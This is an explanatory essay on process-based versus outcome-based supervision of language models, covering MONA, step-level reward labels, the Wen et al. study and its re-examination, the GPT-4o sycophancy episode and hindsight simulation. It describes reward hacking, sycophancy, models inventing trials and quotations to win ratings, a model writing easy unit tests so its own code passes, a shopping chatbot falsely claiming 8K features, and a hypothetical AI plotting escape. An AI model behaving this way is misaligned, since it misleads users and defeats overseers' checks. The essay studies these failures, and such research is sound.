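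The proof rules out one reason to tamper, but it doesn't show that training discourages tampering. Filan (2025) raised this point in an interview with MONA co-author David Lindner. If an action that sets up later tampering earns as much approval as an honest one, training doesn't discourage it, and much depends on what the model happens to try first. In the example, this would be the case if the advice that builds dependence also earned 2.0. Lindner replied that he expects such set-up steps to look strange to an overseer and so earn somewhat less, even if the overseer can't tell what they are for. That is plausible for an agent that interferes with its own tests or sensors, but less convincing for the assistant, because an answer that invites the user to come back with any worry can look merely kind.

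### The price of judging in advance

An action earns little approval if it will work but doesn't look as if it will. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the whole design can't know that. The auditor would also have to single out this question from perhaps a million similar ones that lead nowhere, rather than just find it acceptable, because the AI has no interest in the project apart from the audit.

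Byrnes, like Farquhar and colleagues, mentions Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game went. Training on game results can produce such a move, but training on what experts approve of beforehand probably can't. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of performance in exchange for safety in much more capable systems, and they don't recommend MONA for today's systems. Byrnes suspects the loss could be so great that a very advanced AI would accomplish nothing significant.

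RLHF on single responses already has this disadvantage to a small degree. If response B about iron were the better advice for reasons the rater couldn't see, it would still lose the comparison, and its score wouldn't change even if everyone who followed it recovered. This may matter little for everyday questions, because a careful reader can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. It matters more as models give advice that their raters can't evaluate.

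### An essay that uses both senses

Stuhlmüller and Byun use "outcome" in both senses in their essay, which places systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. They call a search engine outcome-based if its developers tune it so that users rate the documents it retrieves highly. They call a business adviser outcome-based if it learns from returns on past decisions, and process-based if it learns to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known.

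RLHF on the iron question resembles the outcome-based search engine because people rate the final response. It also resembles the process-based adviser because the response is advice, which somebody judges before knowing how following it would turn out.

The two examples can be read consistently in two ways, though neither removes the double meaning. Someone who rates a retrieved document may already have used it, so the rating may reflect a small consequence in the world. Alternatively, the difference may be that the adviser imitates approved actions while the search engine optimises for ratings, since Stuhlmüller and Byun associate outcomes with end-to-end optimisation. Stuhlmüller and Byun place WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions, between the two ends of the spectrum because it learned whichever search strategies led to highly rated final answers. In this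 case the outcome is the rating of the answer, whether or not anyone acted on the answer.

Uesato and colleagues also use the words in both ways. In their experiments, feedback that checks only the end of a solution is outcome-based. In their discussion of tampering, a user's evaluation of an individual action is process-based, and for a chat assistant the natural action is a complete response. They explain in a footnote that the spectrum from outcome-based to process-based feedback applies to any sequence of actions, and that they usually write about reasoning steps because these are the only actions in the word problems. Rating a whole answer can therefore be outcome-based when the actions are the reasoning steps inside that answer, and process-based when the actions are a series of answers to a user.

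### A stricter requirement

RLHF does not meet another criterion in Ought's essay. Stuhlmüller and Byun define process-based systems as ones built on "human-understandable task decompositions", with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. In one of their examples, a person wants to find out whether iron supplements would help. The person might first settle what kind of iron and what benefit the question is about, then search for studies. For each study, the person would check whether the participants were similar, whether it was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and whether the risk of bias was low. The person would then summarise the studies that passed or, if none did, relax the question and start again.

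A system built this way would have a separate component for each of these tasks, and people would supervise each component on its own work. Stuhlmüller and Byun also want to limit how much computation happens inside components that nobody can inspect, so that the system has less room to hide knowledge from its developers. They acknowledge that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training adjusts every layer to make the whole network perform well.

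RLHF on final responses does almost none of this. One large network turns the question into an answer, and the rater's preference doesn't show whether the model considered any studies or discarded the weak ones. A long hidden chain of thought takes the training further from Ought's ideal, but doesn't change whether it meets Byrnes's rule, provided that the model is cut off from the world while it thinks. Byrnes recognises that the two versions differ and limits his essay to Karnofsky's. Training a reasoning model whose raters see only its final reply about iron can therefore count as process-based for Karnofsky and Byrnes and outcome-based for Stuhlmüller and Byun.

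### How the idea lost its name

After the studies of mathematical reasoning by Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues, "process supervision" came to mean scoring individual reasoning steps. Farquhar and colleagues use the term in that sense and list the method among the remedies for reward hacking that they consider insufficient. They object that a developer can score every step and still let ordinary reinforcement learning credit each step with all the later rewards. Training then favours steps that look good and lead to a high reward at the end, so an agent can learn to set up an undesired result through steps that each pass inspection. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards at every step and differed only in how many earlier steps received credit for a reward.

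The rule that Byrnes described in 2023 is now also called "MONA". Byrnes added a note saying so to his essay in January 2025 and put the new name in the title that September.

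## Where does the distinction lie if both descriptions are true?

Both labels can be right because they depend on what counts as an action. The footnote by Uesato and colleagues gives a general definition by applying the process-outcome spectrum to any sequence of actions. For a given division of behaviour into actions, feedback is process-based if a judge evaluates each action on its own, and outcome-based if an action is evaluated by what it led to.

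A single rating of the finished answer about iron is therefore outcome-based for the lines of reasoning inside it and process-based for the answer as a whole.

The definition also applies at other scales. A mark for one line of working evaluates that line directly, but it evaluates the individual words only through the finished line. A single grade for a month of conversations would be outcome-based with respect to the separate answers. Whether a method is process-based therefore depends on which action is meant, and a description of the method needs to name that action.

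### Where one action ends

Uesato and colleagues treat each line of a solution as a step. The model sees the problem and the lines so far, then writes the next line, and the last line gives the final answer. Farquhar and colleagues instead end a step at a reward or at a reply from the environment that the model could take into account. A ten-line answer about iron therefore has ten steps by the first definition and one by the second.

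The two definitions can also coincide. In MONA, a reward ends a step, so the number of steps depends partly on how the developer chose to score the text. A developer who starts to reward every line of a ten-line text turns one step into ten, even if the text stays the same.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that several steps with replies in between are harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because each reply can send the model down a different path. Very long single steps are also hard to evaluate, so the researchers advise developers to shorten steps only until they can evaluate them accurately. A line break makes less difference to evaluation because the model receives no reply there. It is mainly a convenient place for an annotator to put a mark.

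### Three separate questions

Agreeing on what counts as the action still leaves open whether to score it by its results. Suppose two companies both treat the whole answer about iron as the action. One has its raters compare answers before anyone uses them. The other waits six months and tells its raters how the users felt, so its scores take the answers' results into account.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who marks reasoning steps may judge the steps on their own merits or by how they turned out. They add that the category depends on the whole procedure that produced the data, which the code often doesn't fully describe. The two companies could therefore run identical code and still belong in different categories.

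To place a training method, it helps to ask three things about it:

- **Scoring unit:** which piece of behaviour receives its own score?
- **Judge's evidence:** does the score rest on the text alone, on a check against known facts, or on observed consequences?
- **Reach of credit:** how far back from the score does the training update go?

Researchers who disagree about the labels are often answering different questions. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* defines the distinction by the "temporal resolution" of the rewards, and Agrawal and colleagues define it by the rewards' granularity, so both definitions concern the unit being scored. In Ought's essay *The spectrum* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), two kinds of business adviser differ mainly in the evidence available to the judge. One learns from actions that look good in hindsight, and the other learns from actions that look good in foresight.

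Farquhar and colleagues take a position on all three. They adopt the step-level rewards of Uesato and colleagues, limit how far credit propagates, and avoid using outcome information to construct step rewards.

| Method | Scoring unit | Judge's evidence | Reach of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on single responses | Whole response | The text, before anyone acts on it | Whole response |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Whole solution | A match with the known answer | Whole solution |
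| Human step labels | Line of working | A person's reading of the line | That line alone, or earlier lines too |
| Step labels computed from later success | Line of working | Whether continuations reach the known answer | Usually earlier lines too |
| MONA | Everything up to the next reward or reply | An overseer's judgement, without observed consequences | That step alone |
| Reward from real consequences | A response or a longer stretch | What happened after someone acted | Everything that led to the result |

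The entry for human step labels leaves the reach of credit open because the labels don't determine it. Uesato and colleagues made every line its own episode, so credit stopped at the line. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, the process reward for a solution is a sum over its T steps:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

A model that training pushes to maximise this sum can gain by writing a poor line now if it leads to better marks later.

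Human step labels also rest on more than the line being judged. Uesato and colleagues' annotators could see the reference solution. Their instructions defined a major mistake as a line that said something incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Applying the second criterion involves a small forecast of where the line leads.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) includes a mathematics experiment that separates the unit being scored from the evidence the judge uses. Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, with 1 to 200 per problem, and changed only the supervision. In one version, a large reward model stood in for human annotators and scored each step. In another, the same large model judged each solution only as a whole. In the third, a program checked the final answer.

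Step scores worked best at every amount of data. The large model's verdicts on whole solutions worked noticeably better than the answer check. Both methods gave one label per solution, so the evidence behind the label mattered.

Of these, the verdict on a whole solution is closest to RLHF, because the judge can consider the working but gives a single score. Lightman and colleagues were unsure whether this verdict or the answer check better represented outcome supervision. They found the answer check "more explicitly outcome based" but preferred the verdicts as a comparison, because their problem set arguably overemphasized solutions that reach the right answer by wrong working. They faced this choice because "outcome-based" can refer to more than one property.

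The three questions also help describe hybrids. Palandye and colleagues combined the share of correct steps with a check of the final answer, giving the steps a weight of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. All three mixtures produce one number for the whole solution and have the same scoring unit and reach of credit. They differ only in how much each kind of evidence counts.

### Step labels computed from later success

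Human step labels are expensive, especially for difficult mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) replaces human annotators with an automatic method. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates that potential by generating several completions from the step and checking their final answers.

To label a line, they take the solution up to that point and have another language model, the completer, finish it N times. They then compare each final answer with the known one. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

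soft label = (number of continuations with the correct answer) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, otherwise 0

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step (N = 8). If three of the eight reach the correct answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. They trained their reward model on hard labels, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. In total, they labelled the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set.

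In RLHF on final responses, a rater reads the text and gives the whole response one score, so the method is outcome-based in the unit it scores but process-based in the evidence it uses. Math-Shepherd scores each step, but nobody reads the step to check whether it is true. The estimate "remains anchored to the final target", as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts it. These computed step labels are therefore process-based by scoring unit and outcome-based by evidence.

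The outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues was an earlier method similar to Math-Shepherd. It labelled each line using only the outcome of the one solution containing it, whereas Math-Shepherd uses eight continuations. More continuations make the estimate of later success less noisy, but it still isn't a judgement of the line itself.

The face-mask solution illustrates the difference. Its absurd line states that there are two days in a day, then multiplies six by two to get 12. A completer that continues from this line already has the correct number and will very probably answer 12, so the line would get a label of 1.

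*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two such errors. A wrong step can get a good label because the completer corrects the mistake later, and a correct step can get a bad label because the completer goes wrong later. Hard labels make the first error especially likely. Suppose the completer recovers from a certain mistake only 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is

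1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

so the mistaken line gets the label 1 about five times in six. The soft label would be 0.2 on average.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the problem to confusing process reward models, which should judge whether the current step is correct, with value models, which predict whether the solution will succeed from that step. Training a process reward model on computed labels makes it partly a value model.

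Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition adds some noise, but they defend it on the ground that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. Their results support them on final answers. Training Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using PPO with a reward after every line raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using an outcome reward model. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the outcome reward model. However, these figures measure how often the final answer is correct, which is also what the labels predict. They don't measure whether the working became more accurate, which a teacher would need to know before using it to show a pupil the correct working.

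In some newer methods, step labels depend less directly on success. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward model writes a verdict on every step and then one on the whole attempt. It earns reward only when the overall verdict is right, but developers can use its step verdicts afterwards. The method assumes that a model must check the steps properly to get the overall verdict right. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applies the answer label only to the last state of a solution and expressly avoids inferring from a correct answer that the earlier steps are valid.

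Farquhar and colleagues exclude labels like Math-Shepherd's from MONA, because approval must not depend on directly observing what an action led to. The reason for this rule is easier to see with an agent that sends emails than with a mathematics problem, where the rule may seem overcautious because only more text follows each line. If a developer labelled each email by how often the project then succeeded, a manipulative email that worked would get a high label, even though every email had its own score.

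### One question, three winners

The iron question shows how the choice of evidence changes which behaviour gets reinforced. Suppose the assistant writes three answers, A, B and C, unrelated to the earlier pair. The scores and medical details are again invented. Each answer has two steps, an explanation of what may cause the tiredness and advice based on a study. The person has low iron, but nobody knows that yet.

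Answer A is fluent. It correctly explains that tiredness has many causes, but wrongly cites a study of people with normal iron levels as evidence that iron tablets help nobody, and recommends more sleep. Answer B is plainer. It gives the same explanation, describes the study correctly and suggests a blood test, which leads to treatment a few weeks later.

Answer C begins by falsely claiming that weeks of tiredness always mean low iron. It then correctly reports that tablets helped people with low iron in another study, and recommends them. The person starts taking them at once, and they happen to help.

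| Answer | Rating before use | Step marks | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fluent, misreads a study | 0.8 | 1 and 0 | 0.2 |
| B: plain and sound | 0.6 | 1 and 1 | 0.7 |
| C: right by luck | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.9 |

If training reinforces answers that score above the group's average and discourages the rest, as GRPO does, it reinforces A and discourages B and C. The average rating is about 0.63, so A is 0.17 above it, B is 0.03 below and C is 0.13 below. RLHF makes A's misreading more likely because the rater didn't notice it.

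If the score is the share of correct steps, A and C get 0.5 and B gets 1, so only B is above average. If the score is the later benefit, the average is 0.6. C is 0.3 above that, B is 0.1 above and A is 0.4 below, so training favours C most and B slightly.

C's success depends on who asked. Suppose one in five tired people has low iron, and C's benefit is 0.9 for them and 0.1 for the rest. Its average benefit is 0.26. If B's benefit is 0.7 for people with low iron and 0.5 for the others, because a normal test result leads them to look for another cause, its average is 0.54. A company that observed many users would therefore reinforce B. Observing more users can remove the effect of luck, but the company would still reinforce an answer that reliably gets good results by means nobody would approve of.

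The step marks also show why it matters whether a line gets credit for later marks. If each line gets only its own mark, C's false opening gets 0 and A's true opening gets 1. If each line also gets credit for later marks, as in ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, both openings get 1 (0 + 1 for C and 1 + 0 for A).

The labelling rule used by Uesato and colleagues would avoid this particular result, since it counts every line after the first major mistake as incorrect. C's marks would be 0 and 0. But C's sound reading of the study would get no credit, because the rule measures whether the solution is correct so far and doesn't judge each line separately.

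### Byrnes's "shell game"

If the label depends on where someone draws the boundaries of an action, it may seem that a developer can make any method process-based by choosing convenient boundaries. Byrnes describes a similar first reaction to process-based supervision in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He pictured an AI that alternates between thinking and printing out proposals. The printouts alone look like an orderly process, but each one is the outcome of an opaque stretch of thinking, so calling the method process-based seemed to him "almost a shell game".

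He also complained that the idea confused a plan, meaning what developers do in training, with a hope that the printouts show everything important going on. An AI might instead spend its thinking time working out how to escape onto the internet, then print a message designed to win the reader's help.

Byrnes's description is correct. If the AI's thoughts count as its actions, judging the resulting proposal is outcome-based. The same is true of RLHF when the model reasons out of the rater's sight. Scoring each written line doesn't entirely avoid the objection, because each line is also the product of a computation inside the network.

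Byrnes eventually replied that people judge a proposal before anyone carries it out, and that each update covers only the isolated thinking that produced the proposal. This reply doesn't depend on seeing the AI's thoughts. The AI may have thought about manipulating a supplier, but it hadn't sent the supplier anything, so training can't have reinforced a manipulative email for working. The objection concerns what happens within the thinking being scored, whereas the reply concerns what evidence the judge has and which thinking the update covers.

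The reply is convincing for this limited purpose, and it also shows why the boundaries aren't arbitrary. Suppose a developer called a whole month of emails and replies one "action" and had a judge rate it at the end. The general definition would allow the label "process-based" because the judge would be rating that action directly. But the update would run through a month of the AI's contact with the world, which Byrnes's rule forbids however the developer defines an action.

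Byrnes still thinks the amount of hidden thinking matters. Rewarding good proposals also rewards whatever helps the AI produce them, including planning ahead, pursuing subgoals and inventing strategies. An AI with goals of its own could use those abilities elsewhere. A single pass through GPT-4 worries him more than one through GPT-2, and an hour of brainstorming with a giant scratchpad worries him more than either, but he can't say where on this scale the concern begins. A short chat answer and a reply that follows hours of isolated reasoning can both satisfy his rule, so the label alone doesn't distinguish them.

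### Forecasts and observed results

A rater who prefers answer B is thinking about what will happen to the person, but the preference rewards a forecast of the consequences rather than an observation of them. The difference shows if the answer and the rater's knowledge stay fixed and only later events change. If the person who received C had normal iron, the later benefit would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, but the rating would still be 0.5 because the rater had already given it.

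The difference affects what training can find. When a judge scores an answer by forecasting its results, the answer can score well only through effects the judge expects, rightly or wrongly. Any effect that the measurement picks up can raise a score based on observed results, even if nobody understands how the answer produced it.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of giving approval by how safe they expect each to be. In the most cautious version, overseers imagine completing the task themselves and approve of an action if it would help them do so, which is very restrictive because they must be able to complete the task. In another version, overseers estimate how useful an action is, assuming the AI will continue the task, but they don't see what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice, since evaluating a plan is easier than making and executing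 one. An RLHF rater does something similar when judging advice that someone else will follow.

Even if overseers delegate the forecast to a team of researchers or a prediction market, the score doesn't depend on what the action caused.

That changes when overseers complete the task, in a simulator or in the real environment, and base their approval on the result. An action could then earn approval by nudging the overseer towards a particular way of finishing. If the AI itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. With an imperfect simulator, the AI at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, though it gives up most of the benefit they want from MONA.

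Predictions learned from past results are harder to classify. Ought describes a business adviser that imitates actions people chose in advance, but uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose between actions that look about equally good. The predictor scores a new action before anyone has seen its results, so in that respect it makes a forecast. But it learned from past results, so it may favour actions for reasons that no person has examined.

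During reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd's reward model scores a new line from the text alone, but it learned to do so from continuations that had already been checked against the answer. A reward model in RLHF also scores text alone, but it learned from people's opinions. To find the evidence behind either model's scores, one therefore has to look at the labels it was trained to predict.

Human forecasts also draw on past results. A doctor who rates answer B may know from earlier patients that a blood test is useful. That knowledge doesn't break MONA's rule, which concerns the consequences of the AI's own action. The doctor can also usually explain why a test should help, while an opaque predictor outputs only a number. This is a difference of degree, and Ought's "in between" seems a fair description of systems that rely on such predictors.

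### Answer keys and unit tests

An answer key doesn't fit neatly on either side. When a program confirms that a solution ends in the correct answer, 12, no person has approved the solution, and it hasn't affected anyone's life. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that this kind of supervision rests on correctness, "not on the preference of humans".

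The answer key determines the judge's evidence, which is a fact settled before the model wrote anything. It doesn't determine how much of the response each score covers or how far the credit extends. A developer can use one known answer to give a whole solution a single score, or check the answers to subquestions separately. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes StructVRM, a method that produces a separate score for each subquestion.

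Reinforcement learning on final answers is outcome-based in the episode sense. If the model solves its problems in isolation, there is no outcome to observe in the world sense. Such training satisfies Byrnes's ban on signals that pass through real-world actions, so it can't reward the model for successfully manipulating people. It doesn't fit his full procedure, because nobody judges whether the proposal is reasonable. Calling it "process-based" would be misleading, since it gives full marks to the face-mask solution.

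Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its results with the expected ones. They are closer to observed consequences than an answer key is, because a computer runs what the model wrote. If the code runs in a sealed environment and the episode ends there, the only consequences are the few values the program returns. The expected results can be as fixed as the 12 in an answer key.

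Tests are less independent when the model helps to write them. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could pass without solving the full problem. The program that ran the tests worked as intended, but the model had chosen part of the evidence used to score its code.

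## Does judging a response before its effects are known prevent the model from gaming the judge?

No, it only prevents gaming that depends on a response's later effects, such as winning a user's trust this month to get a better rating next month. RLHF on single responses doesn't measure those effects, so the model doesn't learn to game them. The model can still learn to game the rating itself, because the rating measures a rater's opinion of the text, and the text can influence that opinion.

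Suppose two answers to the iron question both suggest a blood test, but one also cites a large trial, which never took place, in which nine in ten people felt better within a week of treatment. A rater with a few minutes and no medical training will probably prefer that answer because it seems better supported, and training will then make the model more likely to invent trials. This happens before anyone has taken a tablet or seen a doctor. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, since the update reinforces whatever text got the higher score.

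### One step is enough

Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking: a policy takes an undesired action and gets a high reward for it. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy needs at least two steps to get the reward. MONA removes the incentive only for the multi-step kind. Their main example of a single-step hack is sycophancy, in which a chat model tells users what they already believe instead of what is true, and they say MONA can't solve it.

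The tired person may already be convinced that they need iron tablets. If they rate the responses, one that agrees has an advantage over one that suggests waiting for a test. Short-sighted training does not reduce this advantage, because the flattering response is rewarded immediately.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, though they call this a pragmatic argument. One of their examples is a program that recognises the expected test cases and returns the expected output for each, which anyone who reads the code can see. An invented trial is harder to spot, because the rater has to look for something that doesn't exist. They also warn that letting a model explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it can make single-step hacking more likely. Chat answers usually contain such an explanation.

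How far a rating can mislead depends on how well the rater can check the text. Suppose a rating is the sum of the response's real usefulness, q, and the rater's error, e, both measured from their averages:

rating = q + e

If q and e are independent and follow bell curves, the average usefulness of responses with a given rating is

rating × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

Var(q) and Var(e) measure how much usefulness and errors vary between responses. If the two variances are equal, only half of a high rating reflects real usefulness. If the errors' variance is three times as large, only a quarter does. This simple model treats the errors as random, but training repeats the selection thousands of times, so it tends to reinforce writing styles that the judge reliably overrates. Usefulness can fall while ratings rise, for instance if an invented trial replaces a true but dull sentence.

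### Approval rises and correctness doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, then wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems, and the researchers could check the programs with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. The researchers used PPO to train the models, which had about 7 billion parameters.

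For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. The other was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this task. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

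The researchers then hired people to evaluate outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
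|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse at choosing between the two answers than they would have by guessing at random.

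One model trained with RLHF, when asked about open-access publishing, chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented quotations full of statistics. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. The models had also fabricated evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find.

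Laziness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### What could the reward model check?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the size of these effects in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

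The model being trained saw little of the passage either. The code cut the text so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model could do little better than guess and then argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

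They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer language model that could take longer texts. They also had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the reward rose. So the full passage accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or prompts had already removed this narrow form of reward hacking.

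This re-examination also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. For programming, they found the code cut off about a third of the prompts, but they didn't test how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

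The two results are consistent if gaming depends on what evidence the judge has. A reward model without access to the passage rewards persuasive arguments, while one with access rewards correct answers much more often. Both versions of the experiment are process-based in the world sense, because the reward model scores a finished response before anyone acts on it, but training improved accuracy in only one of them.

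Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people when raters have good information, but better evidence about what happens when raters don't, which is common. A 5,000-token passage is far too long to read properly in three minutes, and the rater of an answer about iron has no passage to consult.

### Thumbs up

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in a production system, through feedback from users. A user who clicks a thumbs-up may be rating praise of their own ideas, whereas paid annotators judge replies to somebody else's question.

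In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described the model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second statement, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

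Besides the clicks, the update included work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI also said that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", in a passage quoted on the blog of the software developer Simon Willison (2025). These accounts don't measure how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks, so the episode shows only that user approval can contribute to flattery in a deployed product.

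Users usually rate a reply soon after reading it, before the advice has had time to work or fail. Some try out code or a recipe first, so their ratings carry a little information about results. Most of this feedback is therefore approval in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, and it offered no protection against gaming. OpenAI also used thumbs-up rates, among other measures, to compare versions of a model in trials with small groups of users. A flattering model can do well in such a trial for the same reason that it did well in training.

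OpenAI responded that it would revise how it collects feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Users would then judge a reply later, when they know more about whether it helped them.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

Liang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has three models, each with a price and eight listed features. Only the chatbot can see the full list, so the customer has to ask it questions and then buy one of the three or nothing.

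In training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of a person: it played the customer, made the decision and judged the service. In one version, it compared chats right after the conversation, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, it was first told whether the product had the required feature. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each type of shop or service and used them to train small chatbots with both PPO and direct preference optimization.

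They measured real benefit separately from satisfaction. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. If the purchase has the feature, the utility is

lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

A customer who pays $1,800 when a suitable television was available for $1,500 gets 0.83. Satisfaction ratings ran from −1 to 1.

After PPO training on immediate judgements, a Llama-2-7B chatbot reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. A purchase can score no lower than −1, so at least 71% of these simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did. After training on judgements made with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. In the same example, this chatbot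 told the customer that none of the televisions was suitable. Direct preference optimization gave a similar pattern, with utility rising from −0.51 to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test two finished chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

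| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who rated the service straight after the chat gave the chatbots almost the same ratings, although one chatbot left its users much worse off. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the study found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and the benefit they got from the chatbot trained on immediate judgements.

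The participants were shopping for things they didn't need, with requirements the researchers had assigned, and the chatbots gave answers written in advance. Even so, the large difference in outcomes is good evidence that immediate approval can reward false claims in a shop where customers can't inspect the goods.

### Why hindsight helps

Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two expected values. With U for the person's eventual benefit, they are roughly

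foresight value = average of U, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U, given what the simulator estimates about the world

Suppose, in the example of the invented trial, that tablets would really help one in five tired people, but the person puts the chance at nine in ten after reading about the trial. The person's approval rises with that belief, so training on immediate approval rewards text that makes the tablets seem more likely to help. The simulator's estimate stays at one in five as long as the developers leave the conversation out of its prompt. The answer can then change the hindsight value only by changing what the person does.

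The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this argument to work, because the chatbot can't get a better result by persuading it. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, utility after PPO was 0.12, a little below 0.18 but far above −0.71. But errors in the simulator can still do harm. If the simulator overestimates how often tablets work, training will reward advice to take them, even if the chatbot distorts nothing.

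The judge also has to look far enough ahead. If a person discounts later benefits by a factor γ per time step, and the simulation covers N steps, the events it leaves out can change the difference between two responses by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. With weekly steps, γ = 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the limit is 5.9 after four weeks and 0.58 after half a year. A simulation of the first month could therefore miss most of what matters about an iron deficiency.

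Hindsight simulation changes the evidence the judge sees, but not the answers to the other two questions used to classify a training method. The judge still scores one interaction at a time, and the update still reaches back only over that interaction.

The shopping experiment does not show that the judge needed to see consequences. A rater with the list of features could have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought a television. Liang and colleagues compared a judge who lacked this information with one who got part of it through the simulated purchase, but they did not test a judge who could consult the list during the chat. In the corrected reading experiment, the reward model needed only the passage, which suggests that such a judge might have done well.

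### Does hindsight invite worse behaviour?

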